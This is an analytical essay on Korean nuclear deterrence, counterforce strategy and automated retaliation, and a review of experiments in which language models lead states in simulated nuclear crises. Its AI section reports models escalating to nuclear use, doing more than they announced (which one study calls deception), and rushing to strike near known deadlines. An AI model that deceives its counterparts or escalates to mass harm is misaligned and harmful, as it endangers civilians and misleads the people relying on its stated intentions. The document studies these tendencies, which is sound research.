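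Targeting has improved mainly on South Korea's side. Suppose only the South's loss from striking first falls to between 0 and 40, while the North's stays between 40 and 80. The North now sees a 33 per cent chance of a Southern attack, which is still too low to make it strike, so the fear stops growing. But weapons that can destroy the North's arsenal also increase the North's loss from being hit first. If that loss doubles to 200, the North's threshold for striking drops to somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent. A 33 per cent chance of attack will then probably make it strike, and the chain leads to war after all. Strategists call this the "use them or lose them" problem.

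### South Korea's plan to hit launchers and leaders

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces. Almost every country that has planned such attacks has had nuclear weapons, but South Korea has none and intends to use conventional missiles and aircraft. In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), Bowers and Hiim see the plan as insurance against abandonment by the United States. The missiles would give South Korea some deterrent if the Americans stayed out of a war. They would also shorten its path to a nuclear arsenal, since it would already have the means to deliver a bomb.

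Seoul has spent heavily on this insurance. Its 2016–2020 plan set aside about $7 billion for counterforce and related weapons, and its 2020–2024 plan set aside nearly $28 billion. The government announced the larger sum less than a year after President Moon's third meeting with Kim.

A counterforce plan can deter without being reliable. Bowers and Hiim cite the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who argued that even a very risky option can deter as long as the enemy can't rule out its use. Kim would have to weigh even a small chance of losing his whole arsenal. South Korea's will to act is also easier to believe than America's, because South Korea would be defending its own territory. *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) argues more generally that conventional counterforce can help the United States and its allies rely less on nuclear threats.

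It is unclear whether South Korea could disarm the North. In 2016 *Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula* called a combination of counterforce and missile defence "perhaps" technically feasible against a country like North Korea. Lawmakers in Seoul said that year that the North had up to 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. South Korea would probably have to attack them all, because it could not tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. The North has since made this harder. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) describes a ceremony that August at which the North handed 250 nuclear-capable launchers to frontline units.

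South Korea had hoped to build enough missiles to destroy 70 per cent of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. That would help greatly in a conventional war, but a disarming strike must destroy a far larger share of its targets, and far faster. Bowers and Hiim estimate that the South's 59 F-15K fighters could deliver 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first strike, allowing for aircraft under repair.

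Even near-perfect weapons might not destroy all of the North's warheads. Suppose the North has 60 warheads and the South has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 5 per cent. If missile defences then stopped four out of five survivors, the chance that none reached its target would rise to 55 per cent. But the defences would have less than six minutes to react to a short-range missile, and in 2018 they covered only strategic sites in Seoul and the main airbases.

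With these odds, a South Korean president would be unlikely to strike unless an attack seemed almost certain. In the example, the South's loss from striking first is still much closer to 60 than to 20. But North Korean planners can't count on that, because they have to prepare for the weapons working better than expected. The plan may therefore frighten the North long before it gives the South a usable option.

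The North can respond by building more missiles, which costs less than building the means to find and stop them. It has already practised firing several at once and on different kinds of trajectory. Bowers and Hiim fear that it might also use nuclear weapons against the South early in a crisis, while holding back its long-range missiles to deter American retaliation. A Southern strike on hundreds of military targets would be hard to present as limited. *North Korea's Emerging Limited Nuclear Use Strategy*, published by Global Security Review, points out that Pyongyang could describe a nuclear reply to such a strike as self-defence.

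The threat to kill Kim makes these dangers worse. A leader who thinks a phone call could reveal his location may cut himself off just when both sides need to talk. He also has little reason to hold back, or to surrender, if he expects to die anyway. South Korean strategists disagree. An article in War on the Rocks explains that they aim the threat at everyone who takes part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, so that Kim's subordinates have a personal reason to object. The threat might deter officials who could refuse an order, but it gives Kim another reason to arrange for a strike that needs nobody's agreement.

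In July 2024 the United States and South Korea adopted joint guidelines for planning nuclear operations, and North Korean state media said this was driving the North to improve its own nuclear readiness. The 250 launchers appeared a few weeks later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea, South Korea Strengthen Deterrence*. But the North must have started building them well before July, so the guidelines cannot have caused them. South Korea's counterforce plan, which dates from 2012, is a more plausible influence.

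Bowers (2022), in *A nuclear future and the evolution of the military dynamic*, calls conventional counterforce inefficient and thinks past trends point towards a nuclear-armed South Korea. If so, a strategy meant as insurance would end in the nuclear armament that the American guarantee was partly meant to prevent.

### Finding a launcher before it fires

For decades, countries with few missiles could protect them by moving them around or burying them. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons had brought a "new era of counterforce", in which nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. Bowers and Hiim see South Korea's plans as a sign that even a country without nuclear weapons can now threaten a nuclear arsenal.

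South Korea began flying American-made Global Hawk surveillance drones in December 2019, and planned to launch four radar satellites between 2023 and 2025. The satellites can produce images at night and through cloud. Until then the South depended heavily on American surveillance. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, told Bowers and Hiim that the United States had insisted on keeping control of surveillance, partly because it feared that South Korea would drag it into a war. As South Korea gets better at watching the North by itself, the United States loses some of its power to restrain the South.

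The South has very little time to destroy a Northern missile before launch. Its early plans allowed 30 minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher, but in 2018 an American general said the North could fire a ballistic missile in about 12 minutes. A Southern missile would need about six of those minutes to fly 500 kilometres, which leaves about six minutes to photograph the launcher, recognise it and order the strike.

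AI could shorten the last two steps. Han proposes turning the three-axis system into a "kill web" that links satellites, intelligence aircraft and swarms of drones. Software would combine their data and recognise mobile launchers automatically, so a weapon could fire almost immediately. The table gives the chance of hitting a launcher that spends 12 minutes in the open with a missile that takes six minutes to arrive. It assumes the software never misses a launcher and the missile always hits if it arrives in time.

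| | People take 5 minutes to check and decide | An automated system takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One image every 30 minutes | 3% | 18% |
| One image every 6 minutes | 17% | 92% |

Constant satellite images and fast software to analyze them could together expose a launcher that either would miss alone. The software is of limited use if satellites seldom pass overhead, and without it people might need five minutes to study the images. But the software saves time by removing the minutes in which somebody might notice a mistake.

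The software would make many mistakes. Suppose the North has 250 launchers and 25,000 other large vehicles, and the software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It would flag about 238 launchers and 250 harmless vehicles. If the North added 500 decoys that the software mistook for launchers half the time, only about one alert in three would be a real launcher. Comparing repeated images from different sensors would remove many of the errors, but that would also take time.

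North Korea's thousands of fortified underground shelters are a harder problem, because no satellite can photograph a launcher inside one. South Korea could bomb the entrances before the launchers come out, but it would then be attacking with less evidence that the North was about to fire.

Han is describing what South Korea should build but does not yet have. The RAND-KIDA study's "perhaps" is still a fair answer to whether this is feasible, because the result depends as much on North Korean deception as on software quality.

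The North also has trouble with targeting. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), North Korean missiles performed poorly in Ukraine until Russian upgrades made them more accurate, and the North probably still lacks the sensor network needed for precision strikes. This reduces what it could gain by striking first, at least against forces that move. However, a nuclear warhead could destroy a fixed target such as an airfield or port without landing very close to it.

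### Retaliation without Kim

North Korea's 2022 law orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command, an obvious answer to the threat against Kim. Suppose killing Kim would cut the South's loss from striking first to 20 if nobody retaliated, but nuclear retaliation would raise it to 100. If the South sees an even chance that North Korean officers would carry out the order, its average loss from striking first is 60, and its threshold goes back up from 20 to 60 per cent. The order can therefore discourage a first strike even if the South doubts that the officers would obey it.

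Giving officers advance permission to fire increases the risk of nuclear war by mistake. A conventional attack or a technical failure could cut communications with Pyongyang, and an officer might wrongly conclude that Kim was dead and launch. Bowers and Hiim add that North Korea probably has only basic technical safeguards against an unauthorised launch.

The North has not said whether "automatically" refers to officers with standing orders or to a machine. A machine might seem more convincing, because officers could choose to live rather than avenge a dead leader. The first of Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on a Russian nuclear threat over Estonia supported this reasoning, but the researchers told participants outright that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin.

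The second experiment dropped that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 other British citizens. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. The members of parliament in the third experiment put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine was in charge, but they were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate for a machine, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 members, so the result needs repeating.

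The experiments probably overstate what North Korea could gain from automation. Participants learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. Nobody could give South Korea the same assurance about a North Korean system, and the North might be unwilling to let outsiders inspect one closely enough to believe it was on.

Members of the public also thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely under automation, while the politicians saw no significant difference. History gives some support to the public's view. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. In the same period, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike gave biased results because officials had fed it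 mostly information that fitted their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war for training such systems.

Weak points in a command system can tempt an enemy to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics could secretly hack into an opponent's nuclear command network. Many did, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage then launched a nuclear attack.

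### Two proposed remedies

Park (2025) argues that the alliance should rely less on threats and more on defence. Park wrote the paper, *From Punishment to Denial*, for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. Under the proposal, the alliance would threaten massive retaliation only for an invasion or a nuclear attack, and would answer smaller attacks in proportion. South Korea would give up its plans for pre-emptive strikes and invest instead in missile defence, aircraft shelters, spare runways and underground stores of fuel and ammunition, so that a North Korean strike would achieve less.

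Park thinks the present threats are hard to believe in a small crisis because the South has so much to lose. A dozen North Korean guns could cause about $9 billion of damage by destroying a single large factory near the border. If the South did retaliate, Kim could mistake a limited strike for the start of an attempt to kill him. Park argues that promising proportionate replies would give North Korea less reason to escalate, rather than encourage small attacks as critics might fear, because the North escalates largely out of fear for its survival. This may be true of some episodes, but it is hard to apply to attacks the North denies, such as the sinking of the *Cheonan*, since a secret attack is a poor way to demonstrate resolve.

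Shelters would make a first strike less tempting for both sides. If they cut the South's loss from being hit first from 100 to 75, and its loss from striking first stays at 60, its threshold rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Missile defences have a more ambiguous effect. If they reduce the South's loss by 30 points whether the North attacks first or retaliates, the South loses 70 if it is hit first and 30 if it strikes first, so its threshold falls to 43 per cent. Park wants South Korea to use its interceptors only for protection, not as cover for its own strikes, but North Korea cannot tell from the interceptors which use the South intends.

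Han would strengthen the alliance's threats. Besides the kill web, Han proposes a nuclear sharing committee with a real role in operations and a more visible part for American nuclear weapons in South Korea's defence. The two countries have already taken some steps in this direction, with a joint planning group in 2023 and guidelines in 2024. ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, traces both to South Korean doubts that the United States would risk nuclear war for an ally.

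In *The Case for Redeploying Non-Strategic Nuclear Weapons to South Korea*, Peters (2025) goes further and proposes returning American nuclear weapons to the peninsula. This would make the American promise of protection more visible, but bombs stored at a few known airbases would be an attractive target for the nuclear strikes that North Korea already rehearses. Weapons on submarines would avoid this problem, but they would reassure the public less because people could not see them. Park doubts that visibility helps much, citing research that found South Koreans' confidence in American protection did not improve after the United States sent nuclear-capable forces more often.

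The disagreement depends partly on whether war is more likely to start with a deliberate attack or from fear. In the earlier example, fear led to war when each side saw a 10 per cent chance of a deliberate attack and the South could destroy much of the North's arsenal. If stronger threats convinced the South that the chance of a deliberate Northern attack was below about 4 per cent, the South would be less likely to strike out of fear. The North would know this, and each side's fear would stop adding to the other's. Han's approach could therefore work if it deterred planned attacks very effectively. If war is more likely to grow out of a confused crisis, as Roehrig and Logan believe, faster targeting would be dangerous and Park's shelters would be the better investment.

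They also disagree about negotiations. Park would set aside the demand for denuclearisation for now and offer sanctions relief in return for limits on the North's weapons. Both sides could also renounce pre-emption, pull forces back from the border, and suspend weapons tests and joint exercises. Han rejects early arms control talks because they would reward a country that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and warns especially against trading American troops for a limited freeze. Han would keep the sanctions and ask countries on good terms with Pyongyang, such as India, Indonesia and Vietnam, to press it to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

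South Korea's government has moved closer to Park's position. On 23 July 2026, the day Han's article appeared, the unification minister said Seoul would first seek a freeze of the nuclear programme and offer concessions for steps short of disarmament, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?* (2026). The next month Trump cut back the joint exercise. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong responded that the cut did not alter the North's basic hostility. This was only a partial test of Park's advice, because Park had recommended making the exercises more defensive, not just smaller, and Trump asked for nothing in return.

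A mutual promise to give up pre-emption would be difficult to check, since both sides would still have the missiles to strike first. A limit on how close launchers may come to the border would be easier to verify. The satellites and image-recognition software that South Korea wants for finding launchers in a war could also be used to count them in peacetime, but North Korea would have to accept surveillance by the country it fears will strike first.

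## How do AI systems behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Computer programs now play chess and poker better than the best humans, but their methods don't suit a nuclear crisis because they need exact rules and payoffs. Researchers have instead had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lead imaginary nuclear powers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) found that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 such games. Later experiments suggest that this result was partly due to the rules of those games.

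### Searching positions and balancing hands

A chess program tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it estimates how good the last positions it reaches are and calculates backward from there. This works because a chess position is worth the same however the players reached it.

The value of a bluff depends on what a poker program would do with other hands, so the program cannot judge a bet this way. If it bet only when bluffing, the opponent would always call. It therefore needs a plan for every hand it might have.

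The usual way to find one is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times. After each round, it calculates how much better each option would have done than its actual mix of choices, and adds this "regret" to that option's running total. In the next round, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring options with negative totals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this rule regret matching. The method is called "counterfactual" because, in games with several decisions, the program calculates the regret at each point as if the player had deliberately played to reach it.

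A small example is the earlier one-bet poker game with the bet reduced from 100 to 50. Bluffing with a weak hand now wins 100 if the opponent folds and loses 50 if the opponent calls, while checking gains nothing. Both sides start by choosing at random.

| Round | Chance of bluffing | Chance of a call | Average result of a bluff | Total regret for bluffing | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
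| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −50 | −25 | 50 |

In round 1 a bluff is worth 25 and the program's half-and-half mix is worth 12.5, so bluffing gets a regret of 12.5. The program therefore bluffs with every weak hand in round 2. But the opponent has been learning by the same rule and now always calls, so checking would have scored better and its regret rises. The program bluffs a quarter of the time in round 3 and not at all in round 4. Individual rounds keep swinging like this, but the averages settle at the equilibrium, where the bettor bluffs with a third of its weak hands and the opponent calls two thirds of bets.

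According to *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019), researchers used a faster version of the method in 2015 to essentially solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Nobody can do the same for Korea, because the program would need a payoff for every outcome, and analysts cannot agree on what Kim Jong Un wants. A language model needs only a written description of the crisis, but it generates its move from patterns learned from text, so nothing guarantees that its play will approach an equilibrium.

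### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five early models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of eight nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation lasted 14 days and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose from a fixed list of 27 actions. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and cites similar results from 12 later models.

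*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. It is still one of the few studies to compare models with people in the same crisis.

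### How Payne's games worked

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two imaginary superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army.

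On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would really do. The two sides moved simultaneously, then learned each other's actions. Their 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

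The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game. Once a player reached the level of nuclear threats, each action carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three rungs further up the escalation ladder. Only the player who had the accident knew it was unintended.

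### Doing more than they announced

The table shows how often each model's action roughly matched its announcement.

| Model | Matched | Did more than announced | Did less than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Claude's behaviour varied with the severity of its actions, which its averages don't show. When it took mild actions, it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. When it took actions in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne calls this deception. Poker players call it slow-playing, which means acting weak with a strong hand so that the opponent stays in, and is nearly the opposite of bluffing.

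Slow-playing made sense in these games because an opponent who expected a mild move was likely to choose one too, and then lost territory. It makes much less sense for a government like North Korea's that wants to deter an attack, because nuclear retaliation can't deter an attacker who doesn't expect it.

Accidents may account for some of the gap between announcements and actions. For example, Payne's record lists an accidental all-out attack as GPT-5.2's action, although the model had chosen a smaller one. There were 46 accidents in roughly 650 decisions, so if Payne counted them all this way, they could make up a good part of the middle column.

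GPT-5.2 behaved most like a typical bluffer. It issued 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and seldom acted on them in games without a deadline. Its opponents learned to ignore its warnings. The American "fire and fury" warning of 2017 risked the same response.

### Nuclear use and the missing concessions

The models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool. At least one side used them in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side escalated to threatening the enemy's cities in 76 per cent. The first figure, which produced most of the headlines, includes any game with even a single strike. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11 per cent of its actions.

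Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. One objection in the LessWrong post is that the simulated accidents could only escalate the conflict. Real mishaps can escalate a crisis or slow it down, because orders also get lost or delayed, and people sometimes catch a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

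No model told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, even though Payne's instructions raised the possibility. Saying so might not have helped, since a deliberate attacker could claim the same thing.

Nuclear threats rarely made the opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, from warnings to strikes, for which the opponent's next move could be checked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. According to an appendix, the opponent de-escalated in 4 of the 28 cases where nuclear weapons were used, or 14 per cent. These rates are not comparable with Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20 per cent for nuclear-armed states, because Payne required only a milder move on the next turn, not full compliance. It would also help to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional attacks, because nuclear threats helped if that rate was below 25 per cent and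 backfired if it was above.

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took, returning forces to their starting positions, made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. On the ladder where players could pass, waiting was safe and best play led to a draw. In Payne's games, a player who waited lost territory to one who escalated, and a player who conceded lost even more. The players also could not make a binding agreement to divide the territory, which is the kind of settlement that Fearon's two players prefer to war. The United States lost no territory by holding back after North Korea shot down its plane in 1969. If it had lost part of South Korea each time it held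 back, the Korean record might look more like the results of Payne's games.

### What deadlines did

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the games with deadlines than in those without. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

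| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline while its opponents gained territory, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had often taken its earlier restraint as weakness.

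The sample is small, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that GPT-5.2's six losses would include all four open-ended games would be about 3 per cent.

A bigger problem, which Payne acknowledges in a footnote, is that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The games with deadlines included one in which the models read that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another in which losing meant the execution of their government's leaders. A model might use nuclear weapons in those scenarios even without a deadline. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when no deadline was enforced, but the nine open-ended games do not include that scenario.

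Chupilkin (2026) separated the two effects in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. Two models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but only some players knew this. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each condition, using four models.

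| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 65% |
| Two players, known end after ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, unknown end, public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown end | 81% |

A known end is dangerous because of backward induction. Nobody can punish an attack in round ten, the last round, so each side expects one then. Neither side therefore has a reason to hold back in round nine, or in any earlier round. Three quarters of the wars in these games began in round one, and some of the models wrote out this argument. Anthropic's Sonnet model, which never attacked in two-player games with an unknown end, went to war in every game when it knew the end.

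The Korean armistice has no expiry date, which by this reasoning is one of its strengths, because each government can expect the other to be there next year to retaliate or reciprocate. A treaty that guaranteed peace for exactly ten years might be worse than an open-ended truce if both governments expected war to become attractive once the treaty expired.

Even when the models did not know when the game would end, 65 per cent of games ended in war. Of the 52 wars, 51 began in the first round, so games that stayed peaceful through the first round almost always remained so. This is probably because some models were much more aggressive than others and attacked early, rather than because trust grew with time. The long Korean peace may likewise owe more to who the players are than to how long they have waited.

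One of Payne's games resembles the Korean standoff. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the two sides exchanged warnings for 40 turns, never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and finished almost level.

Short deadlines in Korea have not always had the effect they had on GPT-5.2. In 2015, the North's 48-hour ultimatum about the South's loudspeakers led to a negotiated deal, an option that Payne's players did not have. Those games more closely resemble the situation of a government that expects its position to collapse and sees no acceptable way to settle before that happens.

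### Newer games with different rules

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same escalation in their own game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes the game, a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states played by AI. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

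League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes more from a game's goals than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's because it had different goals and let players invent moves, so they cannot say which change mattered. Their third version, however, changed only the goal.

The instruction to win also matters in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a game against a country that could not strike back. Launching always guaranteed victory. When prompted in English, GPT-5.2 recommended launching every time, even when its side was already winning easily. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing badly and never when it was level or ahead. Because retaliation was impossible, these results provide little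 evidence about deterrence, but they do show that two models can respond very differently to the same opportunity.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs in which its side was well ahead and in none of the Japanese ones. The Japanese responses often mentioned the moral cost of a strike, although the prompt did not. But four of the other models launched almost every time in any language, so reasoning in Japanese seems to reduce launches only in models that already sometimes hold back.

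Prompt wording has also affected later models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion. Prompts that emphasized law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

### Playing North Korea

The closest test to the Korean standoff is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in which eight models advised different nuclear-armed states in the same 76 crises. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of their answers for North Korea, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan, the next highest, and 10 per cent for the United States. Most of these answers were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of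 its answers.

This may partly reflect North Korea's real doctrine. The country's 2022 law permits nuclear use in many situations, and the models sometimes referred to a country's own policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It may equally reflect North Korea's reputation in the English-language texts that models learn from. Jensen and colleagues cannot tell which. Their scenarios also deliberately leave out current alliances, including the American promise to defend South Korea.

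*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, also found that country names can change a model's decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this kind of pattern. A South Korean officer who asked a language model for advice could therefore get a different answer by using another model or leaving out the enemy's name.

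A model can also respond differently when given the same prompt again. In Jensen and colleagues' simulated crises, all five runs of the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Payne's 21 games covered seven scenarios and six pairings of models, so most combinations were played once or not at all. The differences between Payne's models are therefore less certain than labels such as "calculating hawk" suggest.

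Humans have also played through a Korean nuclear crisis. The Washington Examiner's *US is insufficiently prepared for North Korea to use a tactical nuke* describes a tabletop exercise in which the alliance chose to attack dozens or even hundreds of targets in North Korea. The North's forces had orders to launch a nuclear counterstrike if Kim died, against targets including Guam, Pearl Harbor and the headquarters of American nuclear forces in Omaha. One exercise cannot show how likely such a counterstrike is, but this one had human players face the problem of automated retaliation, which Payne's games left out.

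### Evidence about machines and evidence about leaders

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. War games with human players are useful largely because the players bring their experience, habits and fears, and can explain their decisions afterwards. Panda and Reddie also expect models to escalate because of their training data. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and the doubts leaders express in private seldom reach the training data.

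No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is a good reason not to use the 95 per cent figure as an estimate of what presidents would do. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that the record may make humans look more cautious than they are, since it contains so few severe crises. More games between models would measure the models' tendencies more precisely, but cannot show whether humans share them.

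The games can still test an argument, such as the claim that a known end date makes war more likely. Chupilkin's experiment holds everything else constant, which historical comparisons cannot do, and shows that players who follow the stated incentives can produce that result. This suggests a hypothesis about governments, which historians could test by checking whether crises with fixed deadlines have escalated more often than those without. The 2015 ultimatum would count against the hypothesis.

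League and Dawson reply to Panda and Reddie that machine decisions deserve study for their own sake, because future leaders may take advice from AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. But a human who makes the final decision may still rely on an AI system's summary of what the enemy is doing, so the system's tendencies could matter long before anyone gives it authority to launch.

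Studying that influence requires games with human players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russia run by AI, which put real pressure on their decisions. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach worries more about AI that advises the players, who may trust it too readily. Researchers could test this in a Korean game by giving some South Korean officers an AI assessment of an ambiguous missile alert, giving others only the raw reports, and comparing how many in each group recommend a strike.

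## Do the Korean lessons apply to the United States, China and Russia?

Deterrence is stable when neither side would gain by starting a war and small shocks do not change that. The Korean case suggests four conditions for it: both sides know roughly who would win, a clear line separates them, power shifts slowly, and each has seen the other retaliate. These conditions draw on Idomoto and Kang's argument about why the war has not resumed, but one case cannot prove that all four are necessary. The table compares Korea with two places where a war could involve the largest nuclear powers.

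| Condition | Korea | Taiwan | Russia and NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known military balance | Mostly | No | Overall, but less so in the Baltic states |
| Clear line | On land, not at sea | Fading | On land, less so in the air |
| Slow shifts in power | In conventional forces | No | Uncertain |
| Tested resolve | Often | Hardly | Only in small incidents |

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Nobody knows who would win a war over the island. A Chinese army would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, which favours the defenders, but many of the American ships and bases that could help Taiwan are within range of Chinese missiles. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon calls this exposure "already a big problem". Optimism on both sides can lead to war,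 and a Chinese general could reasonably expect a surprise missile attack to decide the war while an American admiral expected enough submarines to survive to sink the invasion fleet.

The Taiwan Strait is also coming to resemble Korea's disputed sea border. For decades the Chinese and Taiwanese air forces mostly kept to their own sides of an unofficial median line down the strait. China said in 2020 that no such line existed, and its aircraft have crossed it routinely since 2022. During live-fire exercises in late December 2025, China fired rockets that landed within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's coast.

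China's power is growing quickly. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 nuclear warheads and was adding about 100 a year. A rising power usually does better by waiting, and in the earlier example of two countries dividing money, the declining country attacked. The greater danger is that Chinese leaders come to believe time is against them, perhaps because Taiwan is arming or the Taiwanese are losing interest in unification.

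Trump said in August 2025 that Xi had promised not to invade Taiwan while Trump was president. If Xi did, the promise expires when Trump's term ends in January 2029. Chupilkin's experiments suggest that a known end date can make restraint harder to sustain.

American resolve is uncertain as well. Unlike South Korea, Taiwan has no American garrison or defence treaty, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight. It does this because a firm promise might encourage Taiwan to declare independence, but Chinese leaders then have to guess what the United States would do.

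### NATO's border with Russia

Russia's confrontation with NATO looks more like Korea. According to SIPRI, NATO members together spent about ten times as much as Russia on their armed forces in 2024. But Russia could still hope to seize part of a Baltic state before reinforcements arrived. Resources are also an imperfect guide to what leaders believe, since Russia's government expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022.

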